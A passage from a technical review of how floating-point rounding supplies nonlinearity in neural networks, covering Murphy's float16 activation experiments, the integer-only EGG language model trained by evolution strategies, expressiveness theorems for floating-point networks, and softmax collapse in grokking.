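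He stored grad1 in a table too, because 501 multiplications per activation would have made training slow. A table lookup isn't linear, but the multiplications give identical results, so the finished network can run using only float16 additions and multiplications by constants.

Training entirely in float16 worked badly, so Murphy kept the weights, error signals and updates in float32 and rounded to float16 only in the forward pass, after every operation. With Adam as the optimizer, these networks learned to use numerical error by gradient descent, which had been in doubt in the underflow experiment. They could do so because Murphy took the derivative from the executed function.

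### Accuracy with and without the rounding

Murphy compared activation functions on three tasks, keeping the architecture and initial weights the same within each. Two were image classification tasks, one using MNIST and the other CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour pictures in ten classes such as cats and trucks. In the third, a network had to reproduce the evaluation of who was winning a given chess position produced by Stockfish, a strong chess program. Chess accuracy is the share of about 100,000 unseen positions on which the network's evaluation favoured the same side as Stockfish's.

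| Activation function | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU | 99.39% | 73.11% | 78.17% |
| tanh | 98.93% | 67.82% | 78.53% |
| Logistic | 98.20% | 56.83% | 72.05% |
| grad1 | 97.29% | 53.56% | 78.92% |
| $(x+64)-64$ | 82.66% | 43.60% | 75.41% |
| None | 81.96% | 41.07% | 75.98% |
| grad1, multiplied out | 39.19% | 30.58% | 58.19% |
| $(x+64)-64$, multiplied out | 82.01% | 32.76% | 75.78% |
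| None, multiplied out | 81.98% | 41.04% | 75.98% |

(Leaky ReLU multiplies negative numbers by 0.1 and leaves positive ones alone. The functions tanh and logistic are smooth S-shaped curves.)

For the last three rows, Murphy multiplied the trained weights out into a single linear layer, which is the function the network would compute without rounding. Foerster's post lacks this kind of control. With grad1, accuracy on MNIST fell from 97% to 39%, so the trained network clearly depended on rounding. Murphy points out that part of the fall has another cause, because multiplying by 1.0365 isn't a good straight-line approximation to grad1 and the mismatch can build up from layer to layer. The 39% therefore shows only how badly these particular weights do without rounding. The row with no activation function shows how well a linear network can do.

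Murphy's linear network is a weak baseline on MNIST. The linear network that OpenAI trained with backpropagation reached 92% on the test images, ten points more than Murphy's. His output layer had no softmax because he wanted the linear models to be strictly linear, though he concedes that softmax would have suited the task better. Measured against 92%, the gain from rounding is about 5 points instead of 15, which still removes about two thirds of the errors.

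On chess, grad1 had the highest accuracy of any function Murphy tried and the smallest average error, 0.111 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.117 for tanh and 0.161 with no activation function. On CIFAR-10, it was almost 20 points behind leaky ReLU. Murphy reports no repeated runs, so the small lead over tanh on chess may be luck. The gap between grad1 and the linear network is less likely to be luck, since it appears on all three tasks.

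The staircase $(x+64)-64$ had little effect. The network gained a point or two on the images and lost half a point on chess. (Murphy writes in his summary that the multiplied-out version of this network did worse in every case, but his chess figures show it did slightly better.) For this function, he used the derivative of the written formula, which is 1, so the gradient did not reflect the steps. The comparison with grad1 suggests that a nonlinearity from rounding helps much more when the gradient reflects it, although the two curves also differ in shape.

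Murphy also takes the slight difference in accuracy between the two rows without an activation function as a hint that ordinary deep networks may make use of rounding. On MNIST the difference is two images out of 10,000, and the version with more rounding steps got those two wrong. Small random errors would produce the same result.

The grad1 networks depend less on a particular machine than Foerster's does. Murphy ran many of the evaluations on an ordinary processor with a float16 software library, after checking that its results matched those from his graphics chip. The IEEE 754 standard specifies the rounded result of each addition and multiplication, so any machine that follows the standard and performs the same operations in the same order must get the same answer. A compiler option that allows the compiler to simplify arithmetic, such as `--ffast-math`, would break the network.

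### From curves to a working processor

A chain of additions and multiplications by positive constants can bend a line but never make it turn back, because rounding preserves order. Using the input more than once removes this limit. The expression

$$((x - 4096) - x) + 4096$$

is zero in exact arithmetic. In float16 it gives 0 for $x = -1$, 2 for $x = -1.5$ and 0 again for $x = -2.5$. Murphy found that sums of such expressions could imitate quite different curves, among them a sine wave.

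They can also do logic. The step function

$$s(x) = \left(\frac{x}{256} - 0.4976\right) + 1712 - 1712$$

returns 0 for every whole number from 0 to 255 and 1 for every whole number from 256 to 511, because float16 numbers near 1712 are all whole. Subtracting $256\,s(a+b)$ from $a+b$ therefore gives addition that wraps around after 255, as in an 8-bit computer: 200 plus 100 gives 44. Murphy built the other operations of such a computer in a similar way, and used them to replace the processor in a software version of the Nintendo Entertainment System, a games console from the 1980s. (Ordinary code still handled memory and interrupts.) It played through the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* at about 8.7 seconds per frame. The level has 2,210 frames and so took over five hours. The caption in the paper gives 19,143 minutes, which must be a slip for seconds.

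### Clipping in an integer language model

Sarkar and colleagues built EGG (Evolved Generative GRU), a language model without activation functions. It predicts text one character at a time. Its weights are int8, and training never uses floating point.

Integers are evenly spaced and have no exponent, so they don't underflow the way floating-point numbers do. A linear map executed in integers still differs from the exact map at large values, because the format's range is limited. Clipping these values flattens the line at its ends, whereas underflow flattens it around zero.

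In EGG this happens at every matrix multiplication. Take a layer with 256 inputs:

1. The machine multiplies int8 inputs by int8 weights, all between −127 and 127. (EGG does not use −128.)
2. It adds up the products in int32, a 32-bit integer format. Even 256 products of $127 \times 127$ come to only about 4.1 million, and int32 goes up to about 2.1 billion. The sum is therefore exact and does not depend on the order of addition.
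3. It divides the sum by $16\sqrt{256} = 256$ by shifting the bits eight places, which discards the fraction.
4. It converts the result back to int8, and anything beyond ±127 becomes ±127.

A sum of 20,000 gives 78. A sum of 40,000 should give 156 but gives 127, the largest value int8 can hold. Sarkar and colleagues locate the nonlinearity in this last step, the conversion back to int8.

Each of EGG's feed-forward blocks consists of two such multiplications, from 256 values to 1,024 and back to 256. Without the limits of int8, the two matrices would be equivalent to a single matrix. Clipping makes the block a conventional network whose activation function is hard tanh, a straight line with flat ends.

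Clipping alone lets a network compute exclusive or, which is not a linear function. Suppose the inputs $a$ and $b$ are each 0 or 127, and the network omits the division. The first layer outputs $a$, $b$ and their clipped sum $c$, which is 127 if at least one input is 127 and 0 otherwise. The second layer computes $2c - a - b$, which is 127 if exactly one input is 127 and 0 otherwise. In exact arithmetic, $c$ and the output would both equal $a + b$.

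Clipping alone would not have ruled out backpropagation, since the derivative of hard tanh is 1 between the limits and 0 beyond them. The integer weights are the harder obstacle because gradient descent relies on many tiny changes, and the smallest possible change to an int8 weight is 1.

### Evolution with a quarter of a million copies

Sarkar and colleagues therefore trained EGG with evolution strategies, in a version they call EGGROLL. The usual method draws a separate random change for every weight in every copy of the network. That is slow on graphics chips, which are fastest when many inputs share one matrix. EGGROLL instead builds the change to an $m \times n$ matrix from two thin random matrices:

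$$E = \frac{1}{\sqrt{r}}\,AB^{\top}.$$

Here $A$ has $m$ rows, $B$ has $n$ rows, and both have $r$ columns. If $r$ is 1, a change to a 256 × 256 matrix takes 512 random numbers instead of 65,536. The chip multiplies all the inputs by the shared weights in one operation, then adds a correction for each copy that takes little computation. Each copy's change is very restricted, but the update combines the changes from all the copies and can alter the matrix in every direction. For models with billions of parameters, Sarkar and colleagues report a hundredfold increase in training speed over ordinary evolution strategies.

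EGG uses an integer form of the method. The copies come in pairs with opposite changes, and the program records only which copy in each pair predicted the text better. It adds up these results for each weight. If the total passes a threshold, the weight moves by 1 in the favoured direction, and otherwise it does not change.

The model has six layers of width 256 and about 4.9 million parameters. Its training text came from MiniPile, a public collection of documents. Each copy read 100 characters between updates. In the first version of the work, from November 2025, the population went up to 262,144 copies, and Sarkar and colleagues processed 10 million characters per second on a single H100, an NVIDIA chip for AI. The best test loss was 3.41 bits per byte, which is the average surprise per character of new text. Guessing uniformly among 256 possible characters would score 8. An eightfold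 increase in population lowered the loss by about 0.4.

A later version of the paper, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, extends the population to 1,048,576 and gives a best loss of 3.40. It also compares EGG with a transformer of the same depth and width, trained by backpropagation on the same amount of text per step. EGG did better with a large enough population, but the largest population needed around 180 times as many chip-hours as the transformer. The comparison also favours EGG because Sarkar and colleagues trained the transformer with SGD (gradient descent on random batches), and transformers usually learn much better with Adam.

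On plain English, EGG scores about as well as a table that predicts each letter from the previous one. Such a table needs no nonlinear hidden layers, so a model could reach EGG's loss without making much use of clipping. The loss does show that integer-only training works and stays stable.

### How much of the nonlinearity comes from clipping

Sarkar and colleagues describe the clipping as sufficient nonlinearity for a model without activation functions. The model also has other nonlinearities, two of which would remain in exact arithmetic.

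Layer normalization rescales the values before each block by dividing them by their average magnitude. If all the inputs double, the average doubles too, so the output stays the same, whereas a linear function's output would double.

The other is in the recurrent part, a simplified gated recurrent unit (GRU), which carries a state $s$ from one character to the next. At each character it computes a gate $f$ and a candidate state $\hat h$, both from the current input and the old state. Leaving out rounding and clipping, the new state is

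$$h = s + \frac{(f + 127)\,(\hat h - s)}{256}.$$

The gate $f$ determines how far the state moves towards the candidate $\hat h$. A standard GRU passes $f$ through a logistic function and $\hat h$ through tanh, but EGG omits both. $f$ and $\hat h$ both depend on the input, so their product is still nonlinear, with squares and cross terms of the input. Without the clipping and rounding, only the feed-forward blocks would become linear.

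Clipping can have little effect in EGG's feed-forward blocks before training. Layer normalization gives a block's inputs an average magnitude of 16, and the division by $16\sqrt{n}$ keeps that scale through each multiplication. If the values are roughly normally distributed, their standard deviation is about 20, so the limit of 127 is more than six standard deviations from zero and practically no value inside a feed-forward block would reach it. The running total to which every block adds its output is larger, and a few per cent of its values might be clipped in the top layers. In Foerster's network, by contrast, most first-layer values fell into the dead zone before training began. Training may have pushed EGG's values to the limits, but Sarkar and colleagues do not report how often clipping occurs in the trained model.

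The paper reports no ablation that removes the clipping, only ones that vary the population size and the amount of text per step. It states that leaving out the logistic function and tanh in the GRU was sufficient, but gives no comparison with a model that keeps them. A direct test would be to run the trained weights with int32 values between layers, so that nothing is clipped, and measure the loss again. If the loss barely changed, the gates and the normalization would be supplying most of the nonlinearity. The rounding would need a separate test, because each division discards a fraction, which turns every multiplication into a step function with small steps, much like $(x+64)-64$.

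*Scalable Evolutionary Strategies for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Integer-only Neural Networks* (Moreira Mendes, 2026), a follow-up bachelor's thesis from Leiden University, applies the method to control tasks. Moreira Mendes trained int8 networks by evolution and compared them with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard gradient-based method. The integer networks were competitive at balancing a pole on a cart and at getting an underpowered car up a hill, but fell behind when the car's engine force could vary continuously. On a swinging pendulum task, PPO's performance collapsed over long runs, while the integer networks were more stable. Moreira Mendes also tried 81 combinations of settings on the pendulum, and none diverged. The results are stronger evidence for integer training than for clipping, since a linear controller can already balance the pole.

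## What floating-point additions and multiplications can represent

Foerster's and Murphy's networks each relied on one nonlinearity that came from the number format. Separate mathematical work shows that, with enough layers, rounded additions and multiplications can represent any function of finitely many floating-point inputs, even without an activation function. However, the weights in the proofs are chosen by hand, and the networks are enormous.

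### The classical theorem and its assumption

The universal approximation theorem, which dates from 1989, is about networks in exact arithmetic. Take a continuous function $f$ on a closed, bounded region and any tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$. Some network $g$ with a single hidden layer then satisfies

$$|g(x) - f(x)| < \varepsilon$$

everywhere in the region. The activation function can be ReLU, the logistic function or almost any other nonlinear function. It can't be the identity, $\sigma(x) = x$, because that makes the network linear.

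The universal approximation theorem allows any real number as a weight and assumes exact sums and products, but neither holds in floating-point arithmetic. There are also only finitely many floating-point inputs, so a network might be able to match the target's rounded value at every input, whether or not the target is continuous.

Rounding can break constructions that work on paper. Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Expressive Power of ReLU and Step Networks under Floating-Point Operations*, give an example, which in float32 reads

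$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(2^{23}x - (2^{23}-1)\big) - \mathrm{ReLU}\big(2^{23}x - 2^{23}\big).$$

In exact arithmetic this is 1 for every $x \ge 1$. In float32 it is 1 for inputs from 1 up to 3. Between 3 and 4 it alternates between 0 and 2 from one float32 number to the next, and at 5 it is 0. The two terms differ by 1, and once they are large enough, rounding changes that difference to 0 or 2.

### Memorizing with steps and ReLUs

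Park and colleagues repair the formula by moving the input close to the threshold, without letting it cross, before applying the formula. They then prove that networks can memorize any finite data set under rounded arithmetic. With a step activation function (1 for inputs of at least 0, and 0 otherwise), three layers and $6dn + 2n$ parameters are enough for $n$ examples with $d$ inputs each. With ReLU, four layers and $20dn + 5n$ parameters are enough, but the inputs must be limited to about 16 in float16 and $10^{31}$ in float32 to avoid overflow. In both cases the number of parameters grows with $n$ as it does in exact arithmetic.

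Networks that use floating-point arithmetic also satisfy a universal approximation theorem. For any continuous function of inputs between 0 and 1, some network returns the correctly rounded value at every floating-point input.

The theorems allow at most $2^{p-1}$ inputs, where $p$ is the precision. That is over eight million in float32 but only 128 in bfloat16, too few for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. The limit arises because the network checks its inputs by adding up ones, and absorption eventually stops the sum from increasing. In bfloat16, for example, $256 + 1 = 256$. Later constructions avoid this by counting in stages.

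A step network built this way could memorize the 60,000 MNIST training images, but this is a weak achievement. The network would need about 282 million parameters, over 400 times as many as Foerster's network has, and would output 0 for every image outside the training set.

### The identity as an activation function

Hwang and colleagues extend the theory to a much wider class of activation functions. For any target function, continuous or not, they construct a network that returns its correctly rounded value at every floating-point input between −1 and 1. The activation function has to meet three conditions:

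- It outputs exactly 0 for one input and a value of moderate size for another, and stays between the two in between.
- Somewhere it has a threshold, a pair of neighbouring floating-point numbers at which the output changes. No output from below the threshold lies beyond the output at its lower edge, and no output from above it falls short of the output at its upper edge.
- It doesn't rise or fall too steeply on either side of the threshold.

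ReLU, tanh and the logistic function meet these conditions if the computer rounds their values correctly. The identity also meets them, since it maps 0 to 0 and 1 to 1 and has slope 1 everywhere. With rounded operations, a linear network can therefore represent every function on this range. The result holds for all four formats from float16 to float64.

An activation function can also work in exact arithmetic but fail in floating point. One example is a function that is constant over the whole range of finite floating-point numbers and rises only beyond it. In exact arithmetic, large weights can produce inputs in the part where the function rises, but no finite floating-point number is large enough to reach it.

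The theorem's main purpose is to guarantee robustness. A classifier is robust at an image if no small change to the pixels changes its answer. Checking every change is impractical, so engineers use interval analysis, which runs the network on ranges of numbers instead of single numbers. The resulting ranges contain every possible output but are often too wide. If $x$ lies between 0 and 1, for example, interval analysis puts $x - x$ between −1 and 1, even though it is always 0. Hwang and colleagues prove that some network matches the target function and makes interval analysis give the exact minimum and maximum over every box of inputs. Their intervals follow the machine's own rounding, so the guarantee applies to the function the machine computes. They point out that a network proved robust in real arithmetic can still be open to attack when it runs in floating point.

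The proof also applies to any program that takes a fixed number of finite floating-point numbers, always halts, and returns finite or infinite ones. Even if the program contains loops and branches, some fixed sequence of floating-point additions and multiplications matches its output on every input. Murphy's games-console processor is a practical example of logic built this way. The inputs must be finite because neither operation can turn infinity back into a finite number. The result is weaker than Turing completeness, which requires unlimited memory. A program with a fixed number of floating-point inputs amounts to a finite table, and additions and multiplications can reproduce any such table.

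### An indicator built from rounding

The core of the proof is a network that outputs 1 for a chosen input value and 0 for all others. This version works in float32 arithmetic for inputs between −1 and 1, and it requires subnormals and rounding to nearest.

Let $\omega = 2^{-149}$, the smallest positive number in the format. Every float32 number is a whole multiple of $\omega$.

1. Subtract the chosen value $z$ from the input $x$. Thanks to subnormals, the result is 0 only if $x = z$, and otherwise it has the right sign and a magnitude of at least $\omega$.
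2. Add $\omega$ and multiply by 0.49. Repeat this 280 times.
3. Multiply by $2^{23}$ and then by $2^{126}$. (The single factor $2^{149}$ would be too large for float32.)

Step 2 brings every positive number to $\omega$ and everything else to 0. In units of $\omega$, a few starting values develop as follows:

| Start | After 1 repetition | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | From then on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
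| 13 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −13 | −6 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second and third rows matter most. Starting from 1, the machine computes $0.49 \times 2 = 0.98$, which rounds to 1. Starting from 0, it computes $0.49 \times 1 = 0.49$, which rounds to 0. Rounding therefore leaves 0 and 1 unchanged, while the multiplication pulls all other numbers towards them. The largest float32 number is about $2^{277}$ times $\omega$, so 280 repetitions are enough for every starting value to reach 0 or 1.

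(In their appendix, Hwang and colleagues multiply by 1/2 instead and state that every positive number ends at $\omega$. With 1/2, however, $2\omega$ also stays where it is, because $3/2$ is a tie and rounds to the even number 2. The factor 0.49 removes this small error.)

Step 3 turns $\omega$ into 1, so the output is 1 if $x > z$ and 0 otherwise. Call this function $T_z(x)$. If $z^-$ is the next float32 number below $z$, then

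$$T_{z^-}(x) - T_z(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x = z,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

For two inputs, the network adds the two indicators and applies another threshold at 1.5, which only a sum of 2 exceeds. To represent an arbitrary function, it multiplies each indicator by the desired output and adds the products. Only one product is nonzero, so the order of addition doesn't matter.

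Each step adds a constant, multiplies by a constant or takes a sum, so the network is linear as written. In exact arithmetic, the indicator for a given $z$ returns the same near-zero number for every input.

### Choosing the gradients as well

Because backpropagation ignores rounding, a network's designer can change the reported gradient without changing the output. A small example constructed here uses the expression

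$$u = (x + 2^{30}) - 2^{30}.$$

In float32, $u$ is 0 for every $x$ from −32 to 32, because numbers near $2^{30}$ are at least 64 apart. Backpropagation still returns a derivative of 1. Adding $5u$ to a network's output therefore leaves the output unchanged on this range but adds 5 to the reported gradient.

*Floating-Point Networks with Automatic Differentiation Can Represent Almost All Floating-Point Functions* proves a general theorem about this kind of mismatch. For any choice of output and gradient at each input, some seven-layer network produces both. This holds for ReLU, the logistic function, tanh and three other common activation functions. The number format needs at least six exponent bits, so bfloat16 and float32 qualify, but float16 has five and needs more layers. The result also requires limits on the size of the inputs and, for the logistic function and tanh, on the derivative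 from the loss. If that derivative is 0, the gradient must be 0 too.

The proof places two networks side by side and adds their outputs. The first supplies the output values. It sends opposite gradients back through pairs of identical units, so the gradients cancel. The second always outputs 0 but passes back the desired gradient.

A second theorem shows that the gradient can depend on the incoming derivative in almost any way, as long as reversing the derivative's sign also reverses the gradient's. In exact arithmetic, the chain rule would make the two proportional. The construction uses $2^{E+1} + 2p + 7$ layers (567 in float32), where $E$ is the number of exponent bits.

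The identity activation doesn't meet the conditions of these theorems. Its derivative is 1 everywhere, so backpropagation multiplies the upstream derivative by the same weights for every input. If the upstream derivative is always 1, the gradient that backpropagation computes can't vary with the input, even though the network can compute any function in floating point.

All these gradients are with respect to the network's input. Attacks that search for a misleading image use them, so a network with manipulated gradients could resist such attacks. The theorems do not cover gradients with respect to the weights, which are used in training.

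### Size and training

The indicator construction needs a separate block, about 280 layers deep, for every possible input. A single float32 input between −1 and 1 can take 2,130,706,433 values, and the number of combinations for two inputs is the square of that. Hwang and colleagues need still more subnetworks, because their interval guarantee requires subnetworks for whole boxes of inputs, and one input has about $2.3 \times 10^{18}$ possible intervals.

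A better proof could make the networks shallower, but they would still have to be very large. A network with $n$ float32 parameters has at most $2^{32n}$ settings, so it needs about as many parameters as there are inputs to represent every function from those 2.1 billion inputs to float32 outputs. Theorems about all functions therefore can't explain what a network of practical size does with its rounding errors. In *On Minimum Depth and Width of Floating-Point Neural Networks*, Park, Park and Hwang study the smallest depth and width that ReLU networks need. They find that, depending on the network's inputs, rounding can force a larger or more complicated design than exact arithmetic would.

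The theorems also leave open whether training can find such weights. For the indicator above, gradient descent would fail immediately. If the derivative at the output is 1, backpropagation multiplies it by $2^{126}$ and by $2^{23}$, which overflows, so the derivatives through the two thresholds are $+\infty$ and $-\infty$. Their sum is undefined, and the computer stores it as NaN ("not a number"). Evolution strategies would avoid the derivative, but an ordinary perturbation of 0.01 to a bias of $2^{-149}$ would destroy the mechanism.

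Other weights may still be easier to reach through training. Murphy's networks, for example, learned to use much larger rounding errors with the help of a smoothed derivative. The theorems guarantee that rounding makes such solutions possible, but they give no estimate of how common the solutions are or how much they help on new data.

### Changing the format or the rounding

The existence results hold across formats. Hwang and colleagues note that their theorem holds for ReLU even in two common 8-bit formats, but it assumes that each layer adds its terms from left to right. *Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders* (2026) removes that restriction and allows activation functions whose computed values are slightly inaccurate. For most practical activation functions, its result covers inputs up to about $4 \times 10^{37}$ in float32.

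There are exceptions. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Can Represent Almost All Floating-Point Functions*, identify a necessary condition: for any two different inputs, some choice of first-layer weights must give different values after the activation function. Otherwise, later layers receive the same values for both inputs, and the network must give both the same output. Some smooth activation functions do not meet this condition in float16 on inputs between −8,192 and 8,192.

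A particular set of weights is much less portable. Float64 can represent numbers far smaller than $2^{-149}$, so step 2 of the indicator no longer has two separate end points. Every input converges to about $0.96\,\omega$, both thresholds return 0.96, and the indicator is 0 everywhere. A float64 version exists, but it needs $2^{-1074}$ in place of $2^{-149}$ and about 2,100 repetitions.

The proofs assume rounding to nearest, with ties to even, though the version with 0.49 works with any rule for ties. If the machine always rounded towards zero, 0.98 would become 0 and every input would give 0. If it always rounded up, 0.49 would become 1 and every input would give a positive number. Flush to zero, which Foerster's network needed, also disables the indicator because it removes $\omega$.

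## Softmax collapse: how rounding stops grokking

Foerster's and Murphy's networks use numerical error to compute, but in the work of Prieto and colleagues (ICLR 2025), rounding blocks learning. The error arises when the computer calculates the loss, which guides training but is not used when the trained network produces answers.

They set out to explain why networks usually need weight decay to grok when training data are scarce. *Physics-Inspired Optimizers beyond the Edge of Stability* (2026) gives a recent example, using addition modulo 113 with 30% of the pairs for training. All 15 runs with weight decay reached 95% test accuracy within 22,000 steps. None of the runs without it exceeded 27% in 50,000 steps.

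According to Prieto and colleagues, a network that has memorized its training set keeps increasing its logits because this lowers the loss. Once the logits are large enough, rounding eliminates the part of the gradient that the network needs in order to generalize.

### The precision threshold

How large is large enough depends on the logit margin, the correct class's logit minus the log-sum-exp of all the others:

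$$m = z_t - \log \sum_{j \ne t} e^{z_j}.$$

After the program subtracts the largest logit, the softmax denominator is $1 + e^{-m}$, and the exact loss is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$. The derivative of the loss with respect to the correct logit is $1/(1+e^{-m}) - 1$, and standard programs calculate it in exactly this form.

Under rounding to nearest, a term of at most $2^{-p}$ disappears when the program adds it to 1, so softmax collapse occurs when

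$$e^{-m} \le 2^{-p}, \quad\text{that is,}\quad m \ge p \ln 2.$$

| Format | Precision $p$ | Threshold $p \ln 2$ | Exact loss at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 8 | 5.5 | $3.9 \times 10^{-3}$ |
| float16 | 11 | 7.6 | $4.9 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| float32 | 24 | 16.6 | $6.0 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| float64 | 53 | 36.7 | $1.1 \times 10^{-16}$ |

In bfloat16, a network that gives the correct class a probability of 99.6% already counts as completely certain.

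Liu and colleagues give the float32 threshold as $23 \ln 2$, or about 16. They use $2^{-23}$ as the limit for absorption instead of $2^{-24}$, which lowers the threshold by $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$. They also measure the distance from the correct logit to the largest wrong logit, not to the log-sum-exp. With many classes, this second difference matters more. If all 112 wrong logits in addition modulo 113 are equal, the margin is smaller than the distance they measure by $\ln 112 \approx 4.7$.

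The exact threshold also depends on the order in which the program adds the exponentials. For example, if the logits are 0, −17 and −17 and the first class is correct, each wrong class contributes $4.1 \times 10^{-8}$ to the sum. This is below $2^{-24} \approx 6.0 \times 10^{-8}$, but the two together come to $8.3 \times 10^{-8}$. If the program adds them to 1 one at a time, both are lost to rounding and the loss is 0. If it adds them to each other first, the sum rounds up to $1 + 2^{-23}$ and the loss is $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$.

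The size of the logits can matter too. Liu and colleagues describe PyTorch as adding the largest logit back to the logarithm of the sum. Float32 numbers near 9 are $2^{-20}$ apart, so if the largest logit is 9, this addition would round away a logarithm of up to $2^{-21}$, and the loss would reach zero at a margin of about 14.6.

### Three logits worked through

Barron and colleagues illustrate softmax collapse with the logits 9, −9 and −9, where the first class is correct. In float32 the calculation goes as follows:

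1. The program subtracts 9 from each logit, which gives 0, −18 and −18.
2. The exponentials are 1, $1.5 \times 10^{-8}$ and $1.5 \times 10^{-8}$.
3. The two small terms come to $3.0 \times 10^{-8}$, about half of what it would take to change 1. The denominator is exactly 1.
4. The loss is $\log 1 = 0$.
5. The probabilities are 1, $1.5 \times 10^{-8}$ and $1.5 \times 10^{-8}$. Subtracting 1 for the correct class gives the gradients 0, $1.5 \times 10^{-8}$ and $1.5 \times 10^{-8}$.

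In exact arithmetic the loss is $3.0 \times 10^{-8}$ and the correct class's gradient is $-3.0 \times 10^{-8}$. The other two gradients are accurate, because float32 rounds away numbers this small only when the program adds them to 1.

Training on this example would therefore still push the wrong logits down but no longer push the correct one up. The three gradients also no longer sum to zero, which can later cause spikes in the loss.

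### Why the logits keep growing

A margin of 16.6 means odds of about 17 million to one. Ordinary training rarely produces such confidence, but it arises naturally on grokking tasks because training continues after the network has memorized the training data.

Suppose that the correct logit is the largest for every training example, and multiply all the logits by some $c > 1$. The order of the logits does not change, so the predictions stay the same. The loss, however, falls on every example, because

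$$L = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{j \ne t} e^{-c\,(z_t - z_j)}\Big)$$

and every difference $z_t - z_j$ is positive. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 have a loss of 0.41. Doubling them reduces it to 0.14, and multiplying them by 10 reduces it to 0.00005. Multiplying them by 17 takes the margin past the float32 threshold, and the computed loss is 0. The network has learned nothing new about the task along the way.

Prieto and colleagues call this naive loss minimization. Let $f(\theta; x)$ be the logits that a network with weights $\theta$ computes for the input $x$. A change $d$ to the weights is a direction of naive loss minimization if it lowers the total training loss and, for some $c > 1$,

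$$f(\theta + d;\, x) = c\, f(\theta;\, x) \quad \text{for every input } x.$$

In many networks such a direction is easy to find, because it is the direction of the weights themselves. ReLU has the property that $\mathrm{ReLU}(ca) = c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a)$ for positive $c$. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying every weight by $c$ therefore multiplies the output of the first layer by $c$, that of the second by $c^2$, and so on. With $L$ layers,

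$$f(c\theta;\, x) = c^L f(\theta;\, x).$$

Functions with this property are called positively homogeneous. Setting $d = \alpha\theta$ with a small positive $\alpha$ multiplies the logits by $(1+\alpha)^L$. In a network with three weight matrices, increasing all the weights by 50% multiplies the logits by about 3.4, which takes a margin of 5 past the float32 threshold.

The relation is no longer exact in networks with biases or skip connections (which add a layer's input to its output). But the last layer of every network that Prieto and colleagues studied is homogeneous, so scaling up that layer's weights alone still scales up the logits.

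To test whether training follows the direction of naive loss minimization, Prieto and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between that direction and the weight updates. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. It rose soon after the networks reached 100% training accuracy and went up to 0.9 in the output layers. By comparison, two random directions in the space of the main network's 22,600 output-layer weights would have a similarity of around 0.007. They found the same pattern in networks with and without biases. In a transformer, the alignment was strongest in the matrices that embed the input symbols and produce the logits.

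At a similarity of 0.9, the perpendicular part of the update still has 44% of the update's length. In exact arithmetic, this part could keep improving the network while the logits grew. Lyu and Li proved in 2020 that gradient descent on homogeneous networks keeps increasing the margin relative to the size of the weights, even after training accuracy reaches 100%. Prieto and colleagues argue that softmax collapse stops this process early.

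The growth starts early on grokking tasks because memorizing is easy. The networks receive each number as a one-hot vector, a list of 113 entries that are all 0 except for a single 1, so the numbers are trivial to tell apart. When Prieto and colleagues represented each number by a random 14-bit string instead, memorizing became harder, and training and test accuracy rose together without weight decay or any other regularization.

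### Changing only the precision

If rounding stops generalization, a more precise softmax should let the network generalize further. Prieto and colleagues tested this on addition modulo 113. Their main network had two hidden layers of 200 ReLU units, and they trained it with full-batch AdamW and no weight decay. They varied the share of pairs used for training (40%, 60% and 70%) and the number format used for the softmax, and recorded the fraction of training examples that had collapsed at every step.

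When the network trained on 40% of the pairs, collapse came before test accuracy had improved, which is the familiar case of a network that memorizes and never groks. With more data, test accuracy began to rise without weight decay, then stalled when a large fraction of the examples collapsed. Higher precision delayed the collapse, and test accuracy was highest with float64, lower with float32 and lowest with float16.

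This is the most direct evidence that rounding stops grokking, because changing the floating-point format does not change the exact loss. The 29 extra bits in the softmax affect little besides rounding, whereas a larger training set could help for many reasons. The evidence is weaker for the smallest training set, where float64 did not produce grokking either. Prieto and colleagues take this to mean that higher precision only postpones the collapse, but some other obstacle could also have stopped those runs.

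The result does not depend on Adam. Another experiment used gradient descent and divided the learning rate at each step by the length of the gradient, so the steps did not shrink with the loss. Softmax collapse ended generalization there too.

Plain gradient descent has a different rounding error, in the weights. Float32 numbers near 0.1 are about $7.5 \times 10^{-9}$ apart, so an update of less than half that leaves a weight of 0.1 unchanged. As the gradients shrank, rounding erased a growing share of the updates, and Prieto and colleagues could not demonstrate grokking with plain gradient descent. Exact arithmetic might not have helped much in practice, since gradient descent with cross-entropy and no weight decay would need about $10^{100}$ steps to grok, according to an estimate cited by Liu and colleagues.

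Collapse also occurs when networks train on images. Earlier researchers had made a network grok on a small subset of MNIST by greatly enlarging its initial weights. Prieto and colleagues repeated this with 200 training images and initial weights 100 times their usual size. The fraction of collapsed examples approached 100%, and without weight decay test accuracy stopped improving. With weight decay, the weights shrank, the fraction fell, and test accuracy rose again.

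### Removing the correct class's gradient

Softmax collapse zeroes the correct class's gradient but not those of the wrong classes. Adam can turn even tiny gradients into sizeable steps, so it is not obvious that collapse would stop learning.

To test this, Prieto and colleagues took a network that was on its way to generalizing and, from step 6,000, multiplied the correct class's logit by 0 before computing the loss, so that no gradient could pass through it. Test accuracy stopped improving, while an otherwise identical network without this change continued to generalize.

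The test doesn't isolate the effect of blocking the gradient. Multiplying the correct class's logit by 0 also changes its value, which affects the wrong classes' gradients. In a real collapse, the correct logit is far above the others and the wrong classes' gradients are tiny. In the test, the loss function received a correct logit of 0, so those gradients could be much larger. A better imitation would have kept the logit's value and blocked only its gradient.

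### StableMax

Higher precision postpones collapse but cannot rule it out, because the exponential function soon outruns any format. Prieto and colleagues therefore designed a replacement for softmax that grows more slowly:

$$\mathrm{StableMax}(z_k) = \frac{s(z_k)}{\sum_j s(z_j)}, \qquad s(x) = \begin{cases} x + 1 & \text{if } x \ge 0,\\[2pt] \dfrac{1}{1-x} & \text{if } x < 0.\end{cases}$$

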